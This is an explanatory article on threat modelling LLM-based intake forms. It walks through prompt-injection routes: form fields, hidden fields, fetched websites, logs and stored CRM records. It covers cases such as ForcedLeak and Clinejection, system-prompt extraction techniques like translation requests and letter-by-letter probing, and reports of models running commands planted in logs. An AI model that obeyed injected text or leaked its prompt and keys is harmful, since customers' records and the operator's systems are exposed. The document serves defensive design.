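# Threat modelling for LLM-based intake systems: attacker-controlled inputs, protected secrets and prompts, and outbound destinations

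## What an LLM-based intake system is and how form text can steer it

An intake system is software that receives submissions from outside an organisation and scores, sorts, stores or answers them. Sales enquiries, support tickets and job applications often arrive this way. Older intake systems follow fixed rules, such as adding points for a large company and subtracting them for a free webmail address. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM) to read submissions. An LLM is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can handle a free-text message that no rule anticipated, and it can also write the summary and the reply.

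The model is only one part of an LLM-based intake system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as the software components that put a model to use, including the user interface, the databases and the modules that process input and output. These components matter for security because a model on its own only produces text. The harm comes when the surrounding software acts on that text by sending it, storing it or running a search with it.

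Anyone can fill in a public form, so an attacker can submit text meant for the model instead of the sales team. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to change what the model does. A public form is enough for such an attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that text in a Salesforce web form could expose a company's customer records through a flaw called ForcedLeak. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for LLM applications, for the third time in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking is based more on practitioners' expectations than on incident counts.

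### One submission, from form to reply

Suppose a company that sells software to other businesses has a sales form on its website. The form has six visible fields: name, work email, company, company website, team size (chosen from a menu) and a message of up to 2,000 characters. Two hidden fields record which advertisement or newsletter brought the visitor (the campaign tag) and which page of the site the visitor was on (the page address). The company gets 1,000 submissions a month, about 33 a day. Salesforce sells a close counterpart called Web-to-Lead, which lets a business create a web form for outsiders such as conference attendees, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*.

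An office manager at a firm of 40 architects fills in the form and presses send. Her browser sends all eight values in a request to the company's server, a computer that receives such requests. These include the values in the hidden fields, which are hidden only in the sense that the page does not display them.

On the server, an ordinary program fetches the website she named and keeps the text. This automatic lookup of further information about a submitter is called enrichment. The program then assembles the model's context, which is everything the model will need for its answer. The context starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, followed by the eight form values and then the website text.

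In the first version of this system, the system prompt also contains an integration key, a password that one program uses to log in to another. A developer pasted it there while getting the customer database to work and never took it out.

The server sends the context to the model, which has two tools available. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. One searches the company's customer relationship management system (CRM), the database of its customers and enquiries. The other sends an email to any address. To use a tool, the model produces a short structured request that names the tool and its inputs. The server program then runs the tool and adds the result to the context so that the model can continue. The model has no direct access to the database or the mail server. For the office manager, a CRM search finds no earlier contact with her firm.

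The model then returns a lead score, a summary and a reply. The lead score is a whole number from 0 to 100 that estimates how promising an enquiry is. The server program saves the score and the summary in the CRM and sends the reply to the address typed in the form, without anyone at the company reading it first. If the score is 70 or more, the program also alerts a salesperson. The office manager's enquiry scores 74, so someone phones her that afternoon.

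All of this happens in a single model call, which pauses while the tools run. This design is the quickest to build, and it works well for honest visitors.

### Why the model receives instructions and data as one text

A shortened version of the context for this submission might look like this, with square brackets standing for text left out:

```
You score sales enquiries for our company.
Return a whole number from 0 to 100, a short summary and a reply.
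Enquiries with a clear need and a date for buying score 70 or more.
Integration key: [the key]

Name: Dana Whitlock
Work email: [her address]
Company: Whitlock Rowe Architects
Company website: [its address]
Team size: 11-50
Message: We need to book meeting rooms across two offices by March.
[a further sentence, worded like the scoring rule above]
Campaign tag: spring-newsletter
Page address: [the pricing page]

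Text of the company website: [several hundred words]
```

A person looking at this can tell from the layout that the company wrote the top and the visitor wrote most of the rest. But the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers, and computes which token is likely to come next given all the ones before. The label "Message:" and the extra sentence in the message field are both part of that sequence, and nothing in it marks the extra sentence as having less authority than the scoring rule it imitates.

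Developers can usually send the system prompt and the visitor's text to a model in separate slots. This helps somewhat, because model makers train their models to give the system prompt more weight. But both slots still end up in one context, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, generative models combine the data and instruction channels, so whoever controls some of the data can affect what the system does.

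SQL injection is a similar problem in web development. Programs give commands to most databases in a language called SQL. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's name between two quotation marks. If the text entered as the name contains a quotation mark, the database treats the name as ending there and whatever follows as part of the command. This can let an attacker read or change a whole database through a single form field.

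Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The structure of the command is already fixed, so nothing in the value can alter it, even if the visitor enters a name full of quotation marks.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect the same fix to work for both. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. In an LLM, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can try to detect injections, train models to give instructions priority over data, or mark which part of the prompt is data, but David C objects that all of these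 methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

A second difference comes from the job the model does. A database can store the office manager's name without interpreting it, but her message is useful only if it changes the model's answer. A clear need and a date in March, for example, are supposed to raise the score. The company therefore wants the form text to steer the model, within limits, and has no way to insert the text so that it can't influence the model.

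Whether prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated is a matter of judgement. David C thinks it "very possible" that it never will be in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats in software that calls an LLM, describes it as "currently unsolvable". NIST says only that current mitigations do not protect fully against all attack techniques. None of the three proves that a future model couldn't keep instructions and data apart. But NIST's claim, the weakest of the three, is enough reason for someone running a sales form this year to plan for injections that succeed.

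### Direct and indirect injection

Security writers divide prompt injection into direct and indirect, and injection through a form doesn't fit neatly into either category. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types text into a chatbot to override its instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the model will later read it, such as a web page, and someone else triggers it by using the system.

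An attack through the sales form's message field could count as either direct or indirect prompt injection. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes direct injection as typing malicious instructions into "the chat/input field", which seems to cover the message box. But its examples of indirect injection include support tickets, which people usually create by typing into a form.

NIST's better test is who the primary user of the system is. Injection is direct when the attacker is that user, working with the model through its ordinary interface, and indirect when the attacker is a third party who controls some of the material the model takes in. The sales form's model produces scores and summaries for the sales team, so the team is the primary user and the visitor is a third party. The message field is therefore a route for indirect injection. David C classifies a job applicant's CV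 the same way, in an example where a recruiter's system scores a CV containing a hidden request for approval. If the company replaced the form with a live sales chatbot, the same visitor typing the same words would be injecting directly.

The company website is an indirect route under any definition. It is easy to overlook because the visitor submits only an address and the server fetches the text. An attacker can use both routes in one submission by putting a bland message in the form and the malicious instructions on a site the attacker owns.

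NIST points out that the primary user is the victim in many indirect attacks. Here the primary users are the salespeople, who never see the attacker's text unless they open the original submission. Indirect attackers also tend to get little feedback, with no chat window to show them the model's responses. The sales form gives them more, because it emails every submitter a reply that the model wrote, and someone trying out different wordings can learn from those replies.

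### Threat modelling, data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Threat modelling is a way of finding such problems on paper, preferably before an attacker finds them in the running system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of fifteen practitioners, defines it as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". It comes down to four questions:

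1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, advises against this wording because it suggests that a team has to analyse everything it has ever built before it can start. The advice suits intake systems, where the form, the CRM and the mail server probably predate the model by years, and the team can begin with what the model changed.

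A vague worry such as "prompt injection" isn't a very useful answer to the second question. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a written threat should name the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences. For the sales form, an entry specific enough to dispute or test could read: a stranger with no account submits the form; the model call can search the CRM and email any address; text in the message field leads the model to look up other customers and email their records to the stranger; the company loses customer data and may not notice.

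In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Removal sometimes takes almost no effort, as with the integration key, which serves no purpose in the system prompt. The fourth question is easier to answer later if the team has written down its assumptions. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* lists assumptions among the things a threat model document often includes, so that people can challenge them as conditions change.

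Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, a simplified drawing of where data comes from, what handles it and where it ends up. The diagram has only a few kinds of element, and their definitions here follow a table from Edinburgh Napier University.

| Element | Meaning | In the sales form |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A source or recipient of data outside the system | The visitor; the company website |
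| Process | A part that does something with data | The server program; the model call |
| Data store | A part that keeps data | The CRM |
| Data flow | Movement of data between two elements | Form values to the server; reply to the visitor |
| Trust boundary | A point where data passes between parts that are trusted to different degrees | Between the visitor and the server |

Edinburgh Napier also gives a drawing rule that every data flow must start or end at a process. So customer records can't move from the CRM into an email unless a process carries them, and that process is the place to put a check. In the first version of the sales form, the process is the model call, which also has the stranger's text in its context.

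Shostack says that these diagrams need no extension to cover LLMs. That seems right for the symbols, but placing the trust boundaries takes more thought. Microsoft advises that software may need to treat data that crosses a trust boundary as untrusted, and validate or block it. Most developers would draw a boundary between the visitor and the server without being told. The fetched website needs one too. People are more likely to miss the boundary between the model's output and whatever acts on that output. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on tool-using LLM systems, treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must validate before anything runs.

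The model's output is attacker-influenced, a term that covers any value an attacker wrote and any value computed from something an attacker wrote. The model computes the lead score from a stranger's message, so the score is untrusted until something checks it, even though it has the company's format and sits in the company's CRM. The same applies to the summary, the reply and every tool request.

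The system prompt, the key, the form values and the website text share one context, and nothing can enforce a boundary between them. A heading such as "visitor's message follows" is only an instruction to keep them apart, which the model may not follow.

### The working assumption

The rest of this analysis therefore assumes that the model may obey any text that reaches it. Dehghantanha writes that operators "must assume that any malicious instruction reaching the model may be followed". NIST likewise suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output.

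Models ignore some injected text, but an attacker can try more than once. If an injection works one time in a hundred, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). A hundred extra submissions would be noticeable on a form that gets 1,000 a month if someone were monitoring it, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is refining an attack. Even so, a low success rate per attempt is a poor reason to leave customer records where an injection could reach them.

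"Obeyed" is also a little narrow, because the assumption has to cover text that sways the model without giving it an order. Shostack imagines an LLM that processes expense claims and a claimant who adds a story about a grandmother who, as an employer, found it wiser to approve an occasional expense outside policy than to argue. The story contains no order, yet Shostack expects the claim to go through if there are no other controls. Text that gives the model an order is called instruction injection. Data injection instead uses false or hidden facts to mislead the evaluation, so a filter that looks for commands will not find it.

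David C suggests applying the assumption to design by asking what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. The first version of the sales form in effect lets every visitor search the company's CRM and use an email account to write to anyone. The company would never offer either of these on its website. David C adds that an LLM may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

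## Listing what an attacker can control

Assuming that the model may follow instructions in any text it receives helps a team only if the team knows which text comes from strangers. To find out, the team identifies who last wrote each value that enters the context and grades how much control an attacker has over it.

To establish who wrote a value, the team has to trace it back to a person or to something the company's developers fixed in advance. A program that copied or stored the value doesn't count as its writer, and neither does a model that summarised it. For example, the sales form's CRM search returns records from the company's own database, but if a record began as a form submission, whoever filled in the form wrote it.

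Four grades cover most cases:

- Full control: the attacker can enter any text, with room for several sentences.
- Limited control: the attacker chooses the value, but the server enforces a length, a format or a menu.
- Indirect control: the attacker doesn't send the value but can write to the place the system gets it from.
- No control: only the organisation can set the value.

An attacker can fully control text that reaches the system indirectly. For example, someone who owns the website named in the form chooses every word on it.

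Suppose the first version of the sales form checks nothing on the server. Only the web page enforces the five options in the team-size menu and the 2,000-character limit on messages. The third column contains grades for the form as built, and the fourth shows what simple checks on the server would change.

| Input | Who last wrote it | Control as built | Control with server checks |
|---|---|---|---|
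| Name | Submitter | Full | Limited by length |
| Work email | Submitter | Full | Limited by format and length |
| Company | Submitter | Full | Limited by length |
| Company website (the address) | Submitter | Full | Limited by format and length |
| Team size | Submitter | Full | Limited to five values |
| Message | Submitter | Full | Full, up to 2,000 characters |
| Campaign tag | Submitter, or whoever made the link they followed | Full | Limited to the company's current tags |
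| Page address | Submitter's browser or program | Full | Limited to a list of the site's pages |
| Text of the company website | Owner of that website | Indirect | Indirect, with a length limit |
| CRM search results | Earlier submitters and employees | Indirect | Indirect |
| System prompt, including the integration key | The company's developers | None | None |
| Number and timing of submissions | Submitter | Full | Limited by a cap per sender |

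The last row belongs in the table, even though it isn't a value in the context, because an attacker chooses it and it affects how useful the other rows are to them.

### Inputs that are easy to miss

A menu on a web page restricts only people who use the page. Anyone can write a short program that sends the same request straight to the server, with any text in any field. MITRE's *CWE-472*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that an attacker can change hidden fields as easily as visible ones. OWASP's *Web Parameter Tampering*, last revised in 2010, describes a shop that keeps an item's price in a hidden field, where a customer can lower it before paying, and notes that menu and check box values can be changed too. Attackers can use this old weakness in a new way when an LLM processes the form. In the sales form, they can replace "11-50" with a paragraph of instructions,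 which the model will read under the heading "Team size".

Marketing links usually carry the campaign tag in the web address, and the page copies it from there into the hidden field. An attacker can therefore put text in the tag and persuade an honest visitor to click the link. If the visitor then fills in the form, their enquiry will include the attacker's text.

Browser headers are short lines of text that a browser sends with each request, with details such as its version and preferred language. The sender's software writes them, so an attacker can put anything there. They aren't in the sales form's context, but a developer might add the language header so that the model replies in the right language. They can also reach a different model through the server's logs. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, notes that when a user's input causes an error, the program typically writes that input into its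 error log. Shah planted instructions in cloud logs, then had eight models investigate the logs using tools that could run commands. The share of trials in which a model ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages don't carry over to the sales form, because the tested models had much more powerful tools than its model does. An attacker could still use the same route if the company's engineers use an LLM to read error logs.

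Letting visitors attach a requirements document would add several rows, because the attacker would control the document's text, the file name, and metadata such as the title and author fields. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists image descriptions in file metadata and text extracted from pictures among the places to inspect for instructions. Text in a picture can be too faint for a person to notice. Job applicants have the same opportunity with a résumé file.

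Enrichment fetches the company website, which can contain text that human visitors don't see. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found real sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Those sites targeted agents that browse the web, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also lists much narrower programs as at risk, including ones that only extract product details from shop listings. Enrichment is similarly narrow. An attacker doesn't have to own the site, because the form accepts any address, including a public forum page where the attacker has posted a comment.

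Finally, an attacker decides how many submissions to send and when. Repeated attempts give an unreliable injection more chances to work, and each submission makes the company pay for a model call. Earlier submissions can also change the model's context for later ones. If someone sends four enquiries in the name of one firm, the CRM search for the fifth will return four earlier contacts, which looks like lasting interest from a serious buyer.

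### What validation removes

Validation works best on the team-size field. The server compares the submitted value with the five permitted ones and rejects anything else. An attacker can still lie about team size, but can't put a sentence in the field. MITRE calls this approach "accept known good" and recommends it over searching for bad input, since a list of bad inputs will probably miss at least one. The server has to compare whole values, not just check for permitted characters. MITRE gives the example of a colour field, where "boat" contains only letters but isn't a colour.

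The same check works for the campaign tag and the page address, because the company knows every valid value in advance. It doesn't work for names, because no list contains every real name, and a rule strict enough to exclude sentences would also reject some real names. An 80-character name field can hold a short instruction.

An attacker can put readable words in an email address despite its strict format. modzero's *beyond the at symbol* lists the characters allowed before the @ sign, which include letters, digits, dots, underscores and about twenty other symbols. A mailbox name can therefore be several words joined by dots, which a model reads easily. PortSwigger's *Splitting the email atom* shows that the formal standard also permits quoted text, and comments in parentheses with spaces in them. A server that checks only whether an address is valid may therefore accept a whole phrase. Many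 sites use a stricter pattern that excludes quotes and comments, but words joined by dots would pass that too.

Length limits have a similar weakness. GDS Security (2016) examined an application that limited email addresses to 50 characters and found that an attacker could still use 43 of them freely, enough for code that made some email programs load a file from another server. No LLM was involved, but the lesson applies to short fields in general because a short text can point to a longer one. In the sales form, a 20-character website address brings in several hundred words.

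A more recent case shows that an LLM attack can need very little text. Cline is an open-source programming tool whose maintainers added an AI agent in December 2025 to sort user reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan found that the title of a report went directly into the agent's prompt. A title of about 200 characters, worded as an error message with a suggested fix, made the agent install software chosen by the attacker. This worked in every attempt on a private copy of the project. The message field in the sales form holds ten times as much text, and the Description field in the ForcedLeak attack held 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. A 200-character limit is worth having because it would rule out long, multi-step instructions, but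 it can't justify changing a field's grade to "none".

An attacker can also use the combined length limits of separate fields, because the model reads all the fields together. For example, an attacker can start a sentence in the name field and finish it in the company field.

Validating one field doesn't stop text in another field from imitating it. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a paper for the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) calls this parameter smuggling. The sales form's context puts each value on its own line after a label. A visitor can type a line break in the message, followed by "Team size:" and a number that the menu doesn't offer. The server has checked the real team size, but the context now contains two. The server could safely remove line breaks from names, but honest visitors use them in messages. nccdavid also notes that smuggling may succeed even when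 a program has cleaned the field properly, because a language model interprets text loosely and may accept an imitation with the wrong punctuation.

### The propagation rule

Besides the inputs listed so far, an attacker can influence the model's output, including the fields it extracts from a message.

Computer scientists express this as a rule in information-flow control, a method that attaches labels to data and tracks them while a program runs. Write L(x) for the set of people who influenced a value x. If a model produces an answer y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

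L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

The answer gets every label that any of its inputs had. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this union as the only thing we can currently assume about an LLM's output, because tracking labels through a model is an open problem.

The rule may be too cautious. In the first version of the sales form, one model call reads everything, so the score, the summary, the reply and each tool request all get the same labels: visitor, website owner, earlier submitters and company. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion, and notes that labels become useless when every value has all of them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) uses a narrower rule, under which a label passes to a new value only if the old one causally contributed to it, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes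 another approach, which it credits to Siddiqui and colleagues: work out which inputs influenced an answer, then generate the answer again from those inputs alone. Both approaches are attractive for complex agents, but for a sales form it is simpler to keep the cautious rule and give each model call fewer inputs.

Searching the output for copied text would not justify relaxing the rule. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". In Shah's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, but in 31 of 160 trials it ran a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. It did so in none of 50 trials with harmless logs. The harmless logs differed from the attack logs in more than the absence of an attack, and Shah's classifier was rough,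 but a check for copied commands would have missed all 31 cases.

Attacker-influenced fields differ in the harm they can do. An attacker can make the lead score wrong, but can't use it to pass instructions to another model once the server has checked that it is a whole number from 0 to 100. The summary is also attacker-influenced, but it is free text, so an attacker can use it both to give false information and to instruct another model.

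Suppose the company changes its system so that one model call reads the message and writes a summary, and a second call reads only the summary and returns the score and the reply. An attacker can still influence the second call through the summary, though the developers consider that call safe because it never sees the original message. For example, an attacker writes an ordinary enquiry about meeting rooms and adds that the company's sales director has already agreed to give it top priority. The first call accurately summarises this as "Needs room booking for two offices by March. Sales director has agreed top priority." The summary is in the company's own format and has no label showing that the claim came from a visitor, so the second call could give the enquiry a 95 without either call malfunctioning.

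The summary has made the false claim more convincing by removing the signs of where it came from. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, calls it trust inheritance when a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it, and recommends treating transformed content as untrusted until it is reclassified. Here, the second call's input should have the same label as the message. If the server let the first call return only a month and one of six product names, the claim about the sales director could not reach the second call.

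The trust boundary applies to the model's output as well as its input, even when the model's job is to clean the text. Shah saw Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise a planted command as suspicious, remove the web address that would have received stolen data, and then run the rest of the command.

### Stored text that takes effect later

An injection can take effect long after the attacker submits the form. The server saves each enquiry in the CRM, and other software reads the CRM for years afterwards. Suppose an attacker's enquiry scores 12 and nobody follows it up. Three weeks later, a salesperson asks an AI assistant to summarise the month's enquiries from architects. The assistant loads the attacker's message into its context and may have access to everything the salesperson can see.

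*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes ForcedLeak, an attack in which the security company Noma placed instructions in a Salesforce web form, from which they went into the customer database. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, about that lead. Agentforce then carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions. Noma had compared the form's fields to find the most suitable one and worked out which questions an employee would naturally ask. The second step matters because the attacker can't choose when the employee asks or how they word the question. This was only a small obstacle, since sales staff ask predictable questions about new leads.

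Salesforce responded to ForcedLeak in September 2025 by restricting where Agentforce could send data. A year later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that another set of Agentforce weaknesses, known as SalesBleed, exposed CRM data through prompt injection. According to Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (One malicious lead against the whole CRM), the instruction again stayed in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record. Restricting destinations had evidently not stopped the agent from following instructions in stored form text.

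Besides databases, the stores to consider include caches and the long-term memory that some AI agents keep. Schwarz warns that caches, which keep earlier results to save time, may return them without a new check. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) covers a threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

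The input list should therefore include every place where form text ends up and what reads it there later, such as the salesperson's assistant, a weekly report, or an engineer's log-reading tool. Each reader that uses a model needs its own input table. The CRM should also record the origin of each field, since a single record can hold a stranger's message next to a salesperson's private note. Fixing the form doesn't remove what is already stored, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions.

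### What the attacker knows

A threat model should treat what an attacker can control separately from what they know. For example, the attacker can't change the system prompt but may well know roughly what it contains.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published the rule that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of how it works. Only the key, a short value that users can change quickly, has to stay secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. A design is hard to keep secret and hard to replace once it leaks, so nothing important should depend on its secrecy.

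System prompts are especially hard to keep secret. Most prompts for scoring sales enquiries are similar, so an attacker can guess that one exists and that the model is instructed to return a score and a summary and to favour large teams and early purchases. Cline's prompt was in the project's public files. An attacker can also extract a prompt through a system's answers. nccdavid's paper describes a service that only rates jokes as funny or unfunny. Instead of a joke, the attacker submits an instruction to answer "funny" if the first letter of the prompt is in the first half of the alphabet, then narrows down the letter with further questions. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 26 letters or a space, so extracting a 500-character prompt would take about 2,500 submissions. That is two and a half times the sales form's monthly total, so somebody ought to notice. But the sales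 form also emails each visitor a free-text reply, which can reveal far more of the prompt than a yes-or-no answer.

An attacker who knows the prompt's general form can test inputs in advance. According to nccdavid, attackers who can guess a system's setup can run their own copy and try many inputs without alerting anyone. A hundred attempts would stand out among 1,000 monthly submissions, but the attacker may make them on their own computer and submit only the best wording. This is a reason to assume that the attacker knows the prompt even when it is probably still private.

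The other half of the assumption is that the attacker can't edit the prompt, because it is part of the company's code. Someone who could edit it would have a developer's account and could alter the server program directly, without prompt injection. That is a serious threat, but it calls for different defences. In Cline's case, an outsider could read the whole template but not edit it, and could fill in the slot for the title. The template also had slots for the report's number, which GitHub assigns, and the author's login name, which GitHub restricts to letters, digits and hyphens. The attacker's control would be graded none for the number and limited for the login name and the title, though the title's limit was too loose to help.

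Kerckhoffs's principle allows small secrets that change often. The server could put a fresh random string before and after each visitor's message, so that an attacker who knew the rest of the prompt still couldn't forge the closing string. That would help against smuggled fields, but it wouldn't prevent the model from obeying text between the two strings.

### Finding a missed input in a review

A team that writes the table from memory will list only the inputs it remembers. To find any it missed, a reviewer can save one complete context exactly as the server sends it to the model, then assign every line to a row and record any line without a row as a missed input.

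Suppose a reviewer does this for the sales form a few months after launch and finds that the system prompt now ends with five examples of good enquiries, which aren't in the design document. A developer had added a program that picks five high-scoring enquiries from the CRM each week, to make the scores more consistent. Any visitor whose enquiry scores well enough can therefore get a message into the system prompt, where it will influence everyone else's scores that week. The table is wrong to list the company's developers as the only people who write the system prompt. The grade should be "indirect", and the fix is to write the examples by hand.

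As a second check, the reviewer submits the form with a different made-up word in each field, then searches for those words in saved contexts, the CRM, the logs and outgoing email. If a word turns up somewhere unexpected, the diagram is missing a flow. This search finds only copied text. A summary can pass on the meaning of a message without any of its words, so the reviewer has to trace those flows through the code. MITRE describes tools that do part of this work by connecting sources, where input enters, to sinks, where data reaches another component. Such a tool can't trace data through a model, so the reviewer should set it to treat each model call as passing every input to every output.

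The rows graded "none" deserve the most suspicion, because nobody will design a defence for them. For each one, the reviewer can ask whether the text is a fixed value and, if not, who supplied it. "It comes from our database" is an incomplete answer because it gives only where the text is stored.

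## Listing what an attacker must not read or change

Besides the table of inputs, the team needs a table of assets, the things of value that a submitter could misuse. For each asset, the team has to decide separately whether a submitter may read it and whether they may change it. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorized reading, and integrity is protection against unauthorized change.

| Asset | May a submitter read it? | May a submitter change it? | Harm if the rule fails |
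|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | No | No | The attacker logs in to the CRM without using the form |
| System prompt | Assume yes | No | Altered instructions affect every later enquiry |
| Scoring criteria | Preferably not, but assume yes | No | The attacker decides what counts as a good enquiry |
| Other people's records | No | No | The company loses customer data or relies on false records |
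| Tool permissions | Yes | No | The model gets powers that nobody approved |
| Message templates | Yes | No | The company sends the attacker's words to other people |
| Routing rules | Yes, if they name roles instead of staff | No | Enquiries go to the wrong person or to nobody |
| List of destinations | Yes | No | Data goes to an address the attacker chose |

Submitters must not be able to change anything in this table, but only the keys and other people's records must also be hidden from them. An access key works for anyone who has it, so an attacker who reads one can use it. Reading the list of destinations gives an attacker very little. If the system may email only the company's staff and the person who filled in the form, the company could publish that rule. But an attacker who can add an address to the list can send whatever they get out of the system to that address.

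"Change" means altering the stored system prompt, which the server loads for every submission. Injected text can also make the model disregard that prompt for one submission without altering it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that extra training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95, so the model still follows the user's text in some conflicts. Altering the stored prompt is worse because it affects everyone's enquiries until somebody notices.

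### Prompt secrecy and prompt integrity

A case from early 2026 shows how an outsider could alter stored prompts. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security company's AI agent broke into Lilli, the consulting firm's internal chat and research system. The agent found 22 web addresses that accepted requests without a login. One of them saved search queries to a database, and although it handled the values safely, it was open to SQL injection through the field names. Within two hours the agent could read and write the whole database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 95 prompts were writable.

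CodeWall didn't rewrite any prompts, but points out that a single database command could have done so without any change to the software. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours of disclosure, according to DHInsights, and a forensic review found no evidence that unauthorised parties had accessed client data. The attack used an ordinary database flaw rather than prompt injection, and what the company kept in the database made that flaw more serious.

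The company keeps the sales form's prompt in its code, which is safer because the program that handles submissions has no reason to write there. But visitors could still change the prompt through the program that copied high-scoring enquiries into it each week. Message templates and routing rules may be more exposed. If the company keeps them in the CRM so that sales staff can edit them, and the integration key can write to the whole CRM, anyone who obtains the key can rewrite them.

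Secrecy matters much less for a prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its risk list, advises that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. OWASP argues that the real risk comes from what developers put in the prompt or rely on it to enforce, rather than from disclosure of the wording. One of its examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt states a customer's daily transaction limit of $5,000. A leak does little damage if the bank's other software enforces the limit, but relying on the prompt alone is a problem even if nothing leaks.

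A practical way to apply this advice is to write the prompt as if the company will publish it tomorrow. In the sales form, the integration key would have to go, as would the lowest discount that salespeople may offer or an instruction to give a named competitor's staff low scores. The rule that favours a clear need and a date for buying could stay.

Prompts can also leak without any failure by the model. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) records a flaw in Open WebUI, a web interface for language models. The server sent the administrator's system prompts to every ordinary user's browser, where the user could read them.

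### How easily attackers extract system prompts

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) is the broadest test of extraction, covering 363 models. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code through ordinary chat messages. Only an exact copy counted as a success. The agent got the code from 296 models and failed with 50, while the other 17 couldn't be reached with text prompts.

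Most of the successful attacks were simple. A single message asking for a French translation of the instructions worked on 116 models, and one asking for a rewrite in plainer English worked on another 67.

The newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 did not reveal the code. Against the most resistant models, the agent tried translation and localisation tasks, code and data formats, and requests for visible reasoning in more than 500 conversations each, and none produced the code. But later releases weren't always safer. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports regressions for gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, in a group of tests that includes extracting a secret from the system prompt. A company that switches to another model can therefore lose protection without noticing.

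These results don't translate directly into a success rate for the sales form, because the agent could chat with each model, while a submitter gets one emailed reply per submission. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to reveal a string labelled as a password. Serpa and colleagues point out that a model that didn't reveal the code was only shown to resist the methods they tried. They also cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots people build on top of ChatGPT) vulnerable to prompt extraction.

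An attacker often needs only the meaning of a prompt, which is harder to protect than an exact string. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among 28 extraction techniques according to what has worked on the target so far. They report success with all 41 commercial models they tried, but in most cases they had no true prompt to compare with. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave consistent answers, though a model can give the same wrong account twice. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were word-for-word copies.

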